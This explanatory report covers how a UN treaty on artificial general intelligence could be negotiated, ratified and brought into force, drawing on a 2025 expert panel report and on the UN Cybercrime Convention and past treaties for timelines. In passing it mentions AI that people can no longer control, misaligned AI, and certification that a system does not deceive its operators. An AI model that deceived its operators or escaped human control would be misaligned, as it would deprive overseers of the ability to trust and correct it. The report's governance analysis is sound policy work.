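# Negotiating and ratifying a UN treaty on artificial general intelligence: steps, timelines and the permanent members of the Security Council

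## What would a UN treaty on AGI be, and who wants one?

A United Nations treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed agreement in which states would accept binding rules on AI systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, the UN has not opened negotiations on one. The best-known proposal came in May 2025, when a panel of nine experts recommended a treaty in a report for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel also wanted the UN to study a new agency for AGI, perhaps something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have the most influence over whether these proposals succeed. They hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council and can veto its decisions, and the United States and China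 lead the world in building advanced AI.

### AGI, treaties and the UN

"AGI" usually means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, as METR's *AGI* defines it. Other definitions add conditions. The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation that has campaigned for a UN role, defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at least as well as people do. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* points out that there is no accepted test for AGI, so claims to have built it are hard to check.

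The definition of AGI would determine what a treaty covers. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, separates "early" AGI, which equals people at diverse cognitive tasks, from "mid" AGI, which rewrites its own code and improves itself. Glenn notes that some people say early AGI is already here, and estimates that mid AGI is two to five years away. A treaty that covered early AGI might apply to existing products from its first day, while one limited to mid AGI might apply to nothing until it was too late to be useful.

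A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that consent to it. Private companies are doing most of the work to build AGI, and companies do not normally join treaties, so a treaty would regulate them only through the laws and inspectors of governments that had joined.

*The PGA Handbook*, a guide to the General Assembly, lists six principal organs of the UN. The two that matter for an AGI treaty are the General Assembly and the Security Council. In the Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each. It debates issues and passes resolutions, which are usually recommendations that governments are not obliged to follow. It can also start treaty negotiations and approve the finished text, but its approval does not make any state a party to the treaty. The Security Council has fifteen members and deals with threats to peace.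 Its decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Proposals for governing AGI tend to conflate political declarations, binding treaties and standing agencies, which differ in how governments create them and what they can do.

In a political declaration, governments state what they intend to do or want others to do. They can agree on one at a single summit, no parliament has to approve it, and no government breaks the law by ignoring it. A recent example is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, issued at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

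A binding treaty creates legal duties, but it takes time because each state has to accept it separately, usually after a decision at home. A standing agency is an organisation with staff, a budget and continuing tasks such as monitoring or inspection. States can found an agency by treaty, as they did the IAEA, or by a General Assembly resolution, as they did the UN Environment Programme in 1972. They can also agree a treaty without creating an agency to enforce it, and the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectorate. An agency founded only by resolution can ordinarily inspect a laboratory only if the host government consents. Inspecting AGI developers would therefore probably require a treaty as well as an agency. A body that tracks progress and issues warnings may not need a treaty, and may not take long to set up.

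### The expert panel's report of May 2025

The report came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former Assembly presidents. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a post on David Wood's blog, dates the council's founding to 1992, while Scoop's *Past General Assembly Presidents Voice Concern At Threat Of UN's Marginalization* dates it to November 1997. The former presidents revived the council in October 2022 after a dormant period. Fourteen of them attended its April 2025 meeting in Slovakia, a record according to the final draft of UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

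The Council is not an organ of the UN, which has six principal organs that do not include it. In 2009 its supporters asked the General Assembly to grant it observer status, which the Assembly gives to outsiders. Press coverage has blurred this, as when NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the report as a warning from the UN itself. The report has the authority of its authors and the former General Assembly presidents who commissioned it, and it does not commit any government to anything.

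The former presidents called for the panel at their 2024 meeting in Seoul. They complained that earlier international work on AI, including two General Assembly resolutions, had dealt with narrower systems and neglected AGI. Glenn chaired the panel. The other members were Renan Araujo, Yoshua Bengio, Joon Ho Kwak, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Mariana Todorova, José Jaime Villalobos and Lan Xue. Bengio and Russell are among the best-known computer scientists to have warned about AI risk, and Tallinn co-founded Skype. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, all but France and Russia had a national on the panel.

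The panel urged early action because its members thought AGI could arrive within this decade and expected national and international governance systems to take years to set up. They also argued that states and companies were putting speed ahead of security. They listed six outcomes that early action might prevent, including AI that people can no longer control, help for states or terrorists who want weapons of mass destruction, and a concentration of wealth and power in a few hands. The sixth was the loss of AGI's benefits, in medicine for example, if nobody managed the transition well.

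The panel asked for a session of the General Assembly devoted to AGI, which would consider four proposals:

- A global observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings.
- An international system of best practices and certification would vouch for secure and trustworthy AGI. The text that dw2 quotes under this heading is only a general sentence about benefits and risks. Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, a later set of slides, is more specific: certifiers would verify that a system is aligned with human values, does not deceive its operators and was developed securely.
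- A UN framework convention on AGI would set shared objectives and leave room for flexible protocols.
- A feasibility study would look into a UN agency for AGI, ideally on a fast track.

Of these, only the framework convention is a treaty. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The panel wanted this one to sort AGI work into tiers of risk. Measures would increase with the risk, from standards and licences to joint international research facilities for the riskier systems, and there would be "red lines or tripwires" on development. The report's Dutch edition, *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (UNCPGA, 2025), cites an earlier plan, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024). Under that plan, states would quickly adopt a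 convention on benefits, risks and legitimate decision-making, together with protocols on the most urgent problems, such as public safety and security.

The panel called the convention "needed" but asked only for a study of the agency, and it cautioned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. It set no thresholds for the risk tiers, specified no red lines and proposed no conditions for the treaty's entry into force. Negotiators would have to do most of their work on these points, so the report is better read as a call to start negotiations than as a draft treaty.

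Glenn's team submitted it to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A year later it had led to little at the UN. Glenn's May 2026 slides for the former presidents still list a request from member states for the special session as an item "for discussion", which suggests that no government had yet made one. The same list includes a draft treaty on AI and AGI that Villalobos is leading at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and a possible "Committee of the Willing" to carry out the feasibility study. On this evidence, those pressing specifically for an AGI treaty are mainly researchers, non-profits and retired senior diplomats.

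### A survey of possible models

The Millennium Project had already asked people what kind of global governance they thought would work. It first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts, then used their answers to design a broader survey. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes the broader survey, a "real-time Delphi" that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could read one another's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question.

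Participants rated five models of global governance for effectiveness:

| Model | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, working with a set of narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some functions left to existing international bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that no one owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access by treaty | 42% |
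| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The highest and lowest ratings are ten points apart, and the model with no owner and no central authority came within two points of the leading UN agency model. With at most 229 raters, these gaps are too small to rank the models. The raters were not a random sample either. The Project recruited them through its own national branches and contacts, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. The ratings reflect what a network of interested people found plausible in late 2023, before any government had to pay for such a model or open a laboratory to inspectors.

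The Project also asked what a UN agency should require when it certified national licensing systems, and 57% of respondents rated compliance with a UN convention on AGI nine or ten out of ten. Only an off switch scored higher, at 70%. But the question assumed the agency would exist. It also covered only nonmilitary systems, which left out the military uses of AGI that the permanent members would presumably guard most closely.

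The written comments were more divided than the scores. Some participants doubted that the UN could enforce rules on AGI when it had not stopped nuclear proliferation or held states to their pledges on greenhouse gases. One thought trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research than nation states did. According to the Project's summary, most participants still thought some form of global governance was necessary, with licensing and enforcement at the national level.

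In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from no earlier than December 2022, Glenn warned that it "may take ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify an AGI treaty and establish a governance system. Some experts then expected AGI within ten to twenty years, so Glenn concluded that work should begin as soon as possible. The range, given in the paper's abstract, is a judgement rather than a calculation from past treaties. It covers both the treaty and a working governance system, so a treaty alone could come sooner. In the later slides on the UN, Glenn sets a three-year target for completing an Assembly session, an international agency and national licensing, but does not withdraw the earlier warning.

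### What the UN already has

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The UN press release *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their tasks. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss policy and try to build consensus. Both ideas came from a 2024 UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, as Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports.

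Neither can make binding rules, because the Assembly gave them other jobs. The scientists advise, but no state has to act on their findings. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes their June 2026 warning of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether it acts by itself or malicious people misuse it. They may not say much about AGI in particular. Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told Glenn that it had no working group on AGI, although one group examined misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. He said that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that some resisted discussing the loss of human control because they found it too hypothetical.

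The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was "not intended to forge a treaty", GDN Online reported. Its value so far lies in bringing in new countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue could become more ambitious without new legal powers. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce a roadmap, with a common framework for testing the most advanced models as an annex. Governments could follow such a roadmap voluntarily, but it would become law only if they wrote it into a treaty or their own statutes.

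### Guterres's call of November 2026

Political interest has grown quickly. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, at an AI summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune.

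In these remarks, Guterres spoke of AI in general rather than AGI, and did not ask for a treaty. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN's own news report as carried by allAfrica, describes an even milder request, that states "begin discussions" on a framework. The framework would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries that lack the means to carry these out.

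Such a framework could take several legal forms. Governments could meet most of the list with a political declaration and voluntary standards, and could realistically do so within a year. Independent oversight is harder. If it means that outsiders may examine a company's models even if the company or its government objects, it needs binding law, and across borders that probably means a treaty. Guterres left the choice open and will not be in office to guide it, because his term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. On the day of the summit, the UN had not yet selected his successor. A Secretary-General also cannot start treaty negotiations without a decision by member states.

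## What steps lead from a proposal to a treaty in force?

Member states normally start treaty negotiations through a resolution of the General Assembly, called a mandate. They then choose a forum, agree rules of procedure, draft and adopt a text, sign it and ratify it. The treaty becomes law for the states that joined only after enough states have ratified it. Most of the rules come from two treaties. The United Nations Charter governs what the UN's organs can do, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states make treaties. Many of the Convention's procedural rules are defaults that negotiators can replace.

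The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a useful example because it is recent, concerns digital technology and set the United States against Russia from the start. It covers which online acts states should treat as crimes and how they share electronic evidence. The UN General Assembly mandated the negotiations in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024, but the treaty was still not in force in December 2026.

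### The mandate

Any member state can propose a mandate. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly can discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, and under Article 13 it makes recommendations to encourage the development of international law. The Assembly can pass a mandate at its regular annual session, so it does not need a special session like the one the expert panel wanted for AGI. A special session requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of members (Article 20).

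Under Article 18 of the Charter, most General Assembly decisions need a majority of the members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. "Important questions" need two-thirds. These include budgetary questions and recommendations on maintaining international peace and security, and the Assembly can add other categories by a simple majority. Supporters of an AGI treaty who present AGI as a threat to peace may therefore make the mandate harder to win, because opponents could argue that it needs two-thirds.

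Russia drafted the cybercrime mandate, resolution 74/247, and the General Assembly passed it on 27 December 2019. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) shows 79 votes in favour, 60 against, 33 abstentions and 21 states that did not vote. The objectors included the United States and the European Union, according to Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treat to combat cybercrime* (2019). The 79 states in favour made up 57% of those voting for or against, but only 41% of the UN's members. Under a two-thirds rule, the resolution would have needed 93 votes at the same turnout and would have failed.

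A determined sponsor can start negotiations over the objections of very powerful states, but supporters of an AGI treaty do not yet seem to have such a sponsor.

The wording of a mandate also affects how soon drafting can start. In Resolution 74/247, the General Assembly told a committee to draft a "comprehensive international convention", so delegates could no longer argue that their job was only to decide whether a treaty was a good idea. A mandate to study the options for AGI would be easier to pass, but the Assembly would then need to make a second decision before anyone could start drafting.

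### The forum and the rules of procedure

States next settle where they will negotiate. The Assembly can set up a temporary committee open to all members, as it did for cybercrime, or convene a separate diplomatic conference. In December 1966 it passed a resolution calling such a conference for the Vienna Convention, with sessions in early 1968 and early 1969 (United Nations, 2008). States could also negotiate through the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states that the Assembly elects. Under Article 62 of the Charter, the Council can prepare draft conventions and call conferences, but only on matters within its competence, which are mainly economic and social, so it would be an awkward place to discuss military AGI.

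Governments fight over the forum partly because it can determine the voting rules. When the cybercrime committee met for three days in May 2021 to organise its work, the United States and Russia brought rival plans. Russia wanted the Assembly in New York to run the process, mainly so that a majority could take decisions without consensus, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation. The committee filled its posts at the meeting but settled little else.

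The Assembly set the committee's rules in resolution 75/282, which it adopted without a vote on 26 May 2021. The committee would hold at least six sessions of ten days each, three in New York and three in Vienna. It would try to decide matters of substance by consensus, but if the chair reported that every effort had failed, two-thirds of the representatives present and voting could decide. Brazil had proposed the two-thirds threshold as an amendment. According to the UN's summary of the debate, a speaker for the Russian-backed draft welcomed that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus".

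Some delegates resented how fast this happened. According to the verbatim record, one complained that the Assembly had to act "abruptly" on a proposal that members had had no chance to negotiate. The delegate also warned that a treaty made without the views of the wider membership might become "a mere historical political exercise".

By then 17 months had passed since the mandate. The pandemic caused about nine months of that wait. The Assembly had planned the organising meeting for August 2020 but postponed it twice, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. It later postponed the first negotiating session, planned for January 2022, so negotiators began work on the text more than two years after the Assembly had told them to write it.

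### Consensus or a two-thirds vote

Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adopting a treaty's text ordinarily requires the consent of all the states that took part in drafting it. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. UN negotiators often prefer consensus, under which a text passes if no state formally objects. Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote because a government that dislikes the text can stay silent.

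A consensus rule gives each state a veto over the wording. Negotiators tend to respond by removing disputed duties, making them optional or wording them so loosely that each side can interpret them its own way. This usually weakens the text, but no government has suffered a public defeat, so more may be willing to join.

If a treaty can be adopted by a two-thirds vote, most states can keep a demanding clause over the objections of a few. But those few can refuse to ratify the treaty, and then it will not bind them. A treaty on AGI inspections could still work without many countries that have no advanced AI industry, but it would lose much of its purpose without the United States or China.

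The cybercrime committee combined the two rules, so a single objector could not hold up everyone else and each camp had a reason to bargain. Judging by the 2019 vote, Russia's supporters were 14 votes short of the two-thirds they needed to adopt a text alone. Their opponents had more than a third of the votes, which was enough to defeat a text but far too few to adopt their own.

The final treaty was much narrower than Russia originally wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia sought to include offences such as "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", while the final text deals with hacking and fraud. The name was also a compromise. Most delegations in the last round wanted to call it the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but some did not accept the term "cybercrime", according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention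 on cybercrime*. The official 33-word title includes both "cybercrime" and a long phrase about crimes committed with information and communications technology. States that disagree about what counts as AGI could well reach a similar compromise.

### Negotiation and adoption

Once the rules are in place, delegates go through the text article by article, while the chair circulates new drafts and smaller groups work on the hardest disputes. The main risk is running out of time. For the cybercrime treaty, the Assembly had asked for a draft by its 78th session, which ended in September 2024. A committee that misses its deadline has to ask the Assembly for more time, which gives opponents another chance to stop or redirect the work.

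Adoption makes the text final. A conference can adopt a treaty, or a committee can send its draft to the General Assembly, which adopts it by resolution. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), the UN's guide for treaty drafters, notes that the Assembly has done this many times. The Assembly adopted the Cybercrime Convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, in resolution 79/243.

Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, only the clauses needed to bring the treaty into force apply from adoption, such as those on how states join and what its official custodian does.

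A text adopted without a vote can appear to have more support than it has. A government can let a text through because it expects to lose a vote, has won some concessions, or does not intend to join. The United States let the Cybercrime Convention pass in 2024 and had still not signed it two years later.

### Signature, ratification and deposit

Each state decides for itself whether to sign, so signing doesn't depend on a majority vote. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign on their own authority, while other representatives normally need a document called "full powers" (Article 7 of the Vienna Convention). Signature can bind a state immediately if the treaty provides for that (Article 12), but large treaties usually require ratification afterwards.

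Even before ratification, Article 18 forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a ban on some kind of AGI development and then hurried to finish the banned system might break this rule, but it could free itself by announcing that it would not ratify.

Viet Nam hosted the signing ceremony for the Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Seventy-two states signed there, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. More states signed in 2026, including Germany in June, Canada in July, and India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway in September. *The Much-Criticized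 UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026. States can sign until 31 December 2026.

Ratification is the hardest step to predict, because it depends on separate decisions by dozens of states. Before ratifying, a government may need approval from parliament, new criminal laws or money for a new office. The treaty usually doesn't require states to ratify quickly, or at all. A state that did not sign in time can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect (Article 15).

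The UN cybercrime convention needs 40 ratifications, and more than a year after the Hanoi ceremony it had three. The UN's status page, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, lists Qatar on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Viet Nam on 17 April. After the ceremony, the Global Initiative had thought that reaching 40 "should not take long". Russia, which had wanted the treaty most, planned to submit it to its parliament only by the end of 2026, Meduza reports.

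A state can also ratify with reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows them unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with its object and purpose. The first three ratifiers all used reservations to reject the clause under which disputes can go to the International Court of Justice, and Qatar also rejected three other articles as contrary to Islamic law, national law and its social values. The drafters of an AGI treaty could ban reservations so that no party could exempt itself from inspections, for example, but some governments might then refuse to join.

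Ratification takes international effect when the state deposits the signed document with the treaty's custodian, called the depositary (Article 16). The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, including this one. The depositary keeps the original text, checks that documents are in proper form and tells other states which states have joined. It must act impartially (Article 76), so a Secretary-General who wanted an AGI treaty could not waive the treaty's conditions to bring it into force sooner.

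### Entry into force

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force as its text provides. If the text has no such provision, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. The UN handbook reports that this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is hard to achieve. Negotiators instead choose a lower threshold for participation.

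The number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force varies widely. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention needed 40, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60. A treaty with a low threshold can take effect quickly but may begin with few members and little money. A high threshold ensures broader support at the start, but early ratifiers have to wait for others. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states, which can cause long delays.

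Most treaties then add a waiting period, usually between 30 days and a year, so that governments can pass the necessary laws and the depositary can notify everyone. The Cybercrime Convention enters into force on the 90th day after the 40th ratification. Even if the 37 ratifications still needed had all been deposited on 5 December 2026, it could not have entered into force before March 2027, more than seven years after the mandate.

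Even once in force, the treaty covers only the states that have ratified it, and later members join one by one (Article 24(3)). An AGI treaty could therefore be in force among 40 states while the leading AI companies worked in countries it did not cover.

### Registration and the first meeting of the parties

Article 102 of the Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. The rule is meant to prevent secret diplomacy. No party can rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. The Secretariat automatically registers treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, without a vote.

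The first meeting of the parties can be much harder. There, the parties decide how they will review one another's conduct, who may attend and how they will vote. The negotiating committee for the Cybercrime Convention was supposed to draft these rules in advance, but it met in January 2026 and failed to agree, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The main dispute was over the role of outside groups. Proposals dealt with how long these groups could keep their observer status, when they could speak and whether they could refer to the situation in a particular country. A similar dispute over an AGI treaty could decide whether independent researchers may present evidence about a named government or its companies.

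States can use protocols to reopen arguments that seemed to be over. The cybercrime committee also has a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and states will meet in January 2027 to consider one, although the main treaty has not yet been tried. Anjum and Abdalla describe a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, and would expand electronic surveillance. China wants to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. The EU and the United Kingdom want states to show first that existing law leaves a gap.

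The expert panel proposed a framework convention for AGI. If negotiators leave the hard questions to protocols, they can finish the convention sooner, but they will have to repeat most of these steps for the protocols. States that lost an argument the first time will then have another chance to win it.

### How states could create an agency

An agency for AGI could take three main legal forms, and two of them need a treaty.

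| Form | How states create it | Needs a treaty? | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN specialized agency | A founding treaty, then an agreement with the UN under Article 63 | Yes | UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) |
| Autonomous body tied to the UN | A founding treaty, then a separate agreement with the UN | Yes | IAEA |
| Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | An Assembly resolution under Article 22 | No | UN Environment Programme |

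A specialized agency is a separate organisation with its own members, budget and governing bodies. States create it by "intergovernmental agreement" (Article 57 of the Charter), and it works in economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related fields. The UN can start the negotiations to create one (Article 59). The Economic and Social Council then agrees the terms of the new agency's relationship with the UN, and the General Assembly approves them (Article 63). This form would suit an AGI agency that mainly set technical standards and helped poorer countries use the technology.

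The treaty that founds an agency can have unusual conditions for entry into force, because an agency needs money as well as members. UNIDO's constitution of 1979 required 80 states to ratify it, consult one another and then notify the depositary that they agreed to bring it into force. A genetic engineering centre founded in 1983 similarly required its members to satisfy themselves first that they had enough funding. The founders of an AGI agency might want the same assurance, since they would need to hire scarce and expensive experts. Reservations to a founding treaty are also harder to make, because the agency's competent organ must accept them unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 20(3) of the Vienna Convention).

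The IAEA is not a specialized agency, and Article 81 of the Vienna Convention lists it separately. It works on security as well as economic development and can report violations to the Security Council, which makes it the closer model for an agency that would inspect AGI laboratories. The Charter sets out no detailed procedure for creating such a body, so the founders would have more freedom to decide its powers and its link to the UN, but also more to negotiate.

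Creating a subsidiary organ is by far the quickest option. The General Assembly can do it in a single resolution, normally by a simple majority, and no state has to ratify anything. The scientific panel on AI began this way. But the Assembly can also change the organ's mandate, and funding it from the UN's regular budget requires a two-thirds vote under Article 18 of the UN Charter. The Assembly also cannot give the organ a right to compel inspections, because it has no such right itself.

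States could start with a subsidiary organ and negotiate a treaty later, as they did with UNIDO. The General Assembly created UNIDO by resolution in 1966, and states wrote its constitution 13 years later. An AGI observatory could begin by collecting information that governments and companies chose to share, while negotiators worked on a treaty that would give it, or a successor, the right to require more information.

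## How long have comparable treaties taken?

Sixteen major treaties took a median of 3.4 years to go from a mandate to an adopted text. Thirteen of them are now in force, and those took a median of 5.1 years from mandate to entry into force. The IAEA's founding treaty took 2.6 years to enter into force, and the Law of the Sea Convention took almost 24. The nuclear test ban treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force.

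### When to start the clock

How long a treaty took depends on where the count begins. The campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty goes back to the early 1990s, and the UN process took seven years, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*. But the General Assembly ordered a conference to write the treaty only in December 2009, and the text took 3.3 years from then.

The figures in this section are counted from the day an authorized body first told negotiators to write a treaty. Decisions to study whether a treaty is a good idea are not counted as the start. The authorized body was the General Assembly for most of the sixteen treaties. For the rest, it was the World Health Organization's assembly, the governing council of the UN Environment Programme, the parties to an earlier treaty, or the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that negotiates arms control by consensus.

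The first period runs from the mandate to adoption, the second from adoption to entry into force, and the third from entry into force to a working institution. For unfinished treaties, the count stops at 5 December 2026.

This rule makes the durations look shorter, because it leaves out the years that governments spend deciding whether to negotiate. For four of the sixteen treaties, governments held formal preparatory talks before ordering a draft: chemical weapons from 1980, the International Criminal Court from 1994, the arms trade from 2006 and the high seas from 2015. Counting from those dates raises the median time to adoption from 3.4 to 3.8 years, and the time for the high seas treaty from 5.5 to 8 years. If governments spent two years studying an AGI treaty before agreeing to draft one, that would add two years to the figures below.

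### Dates for sixteen treaties

| Treaty | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Years to adoption | Years from adoption to force | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Dec 1954 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nov 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Dec 1970 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 23.9 |
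| Chemical Weapons Convention | Feb 1984 | Sep 1992 | Apr 1997 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Mar 1985 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear test ban | Aug 1993 | Sep 1996 | Not in force | 3.1 | 30.2 so far | 33.3 so far |
| Rome Statute (International Criminal Court) | Dec 1995 | Jul 1998 | Jul 2002 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
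| Tobacco convention | May 1999 | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | Feb 2009 | Oct 2013 | Aug 2017 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Dec 2009 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Dec 2016 | Jul 2017 | Jan 2021 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| High seas treaty | Dec 2017 | Jun 2023 | Jan 2026 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
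| Cybercrime Convention | Dec 2019 | Dec 2024 | Not in force | 5.0 | 1.9 so far | 6.9 so far |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not in force | 3.5 | 1.5 so far | 5.0 so far |

The two periods do not always add up to the total because of rounding. The IAEA row fits the rule loosely, because a few governments were already discussing the agency when the Assembly endorsed it in its resolution of December 1954. The 1.9 years exclude that earlier work.

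The time to adoption ranges from 0.5 to 11.4 years. The thirteen treaties in force took a median of 1.9 years to go from adoption to entry into force, with a range of 0.8 to 12.5. Quick adoption does not predict quick entry into force. States negotiated the nuclear weapons ban in less than seven months, but it took three and a half years to enter into force. The Paris Agreement took four years to negotiate and less than one to enter into force.

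The waiting period after the last required ratification accounts for only a few months of this time. The Arms Trade Treaty met its conditions for entry into force on 25 September 2014 and took effect 90 days later, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014). The high seas treaty met its conditions on 19 September 2025 and took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

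These treaties are famous, and famous treaties may move faster because governments and the press push for them. Obscure treaties can be slow even when they need few ratifications. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, a UN convention on mediated business settlements needed three ratifications and took 1.7 years from adoption to entry into force. An agreement on paperless trade in Asia and the Pacific needed five and took 4.8 years.

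Framework conventions also look faster in the table than they are in practice, because binding limits may come only with a later protocol. The climate convention has the second-shortest total, 3.2 years, but it set no binding emission targets for any country. The Kyoto Protocol did, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than 14 years after the Assembly's first mandate on climate. The ozone treaties were faster. Governments began work on a framework convention in 1981, and binding cuts took effect with the Montreal Protocol in January 1989, less than eight years later. The expert panel's proposal for AGI has the same two-stage design, so even if the first stage is quick, the most dangerous work could remain unregulated until a protocol enters into force.

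### From entry into force to a working institution

The parties to a new treaty usually meet soon after it takes effect. Eleven of the thirteen treaties in force set up regular meetings that have begun, and the median wait for the first meeting was about two months. The Law of the Sea Convention's seabed authority held its first assembly on the day the convention entered into force. The parties to the Rome Statute met within about two months, in September 2002, as *Criminal court statute comes into force* had announced. The longest wait was 17 months, for the nuclear weapons ban. The high seas treaty requires a first meeting by January 2027.

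However, an institution can take years after its first meeting to begin work such as trials or inspections. The International Criminal Court swore in its first judges in March 2003 but did not open its first trial until January 2009, six and a half years after its statute took effect. The IAEA held its first general conference two months after its statute took effect, but it approved its first system of inspection rules in 1961 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, about five years after it was founded.

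The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did much better, with inspectors at work within weeks of the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force in April 1997. This was possible because a preparatory commission had spent the four-year wait for ratifications hiring and training staff and writing procedures.

Signatories of the nuclear test ban treaty set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, ten weeks after the treaty's adoption, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. The commission has since built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and runs it even though the treaty is not yet in force. It cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Signatories of an AGI treaty could probably set up a technical secretariat in the same way, but compulsory laboratory visits would have to wait until that treaty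 entered into force.

### Treaties with inspectors

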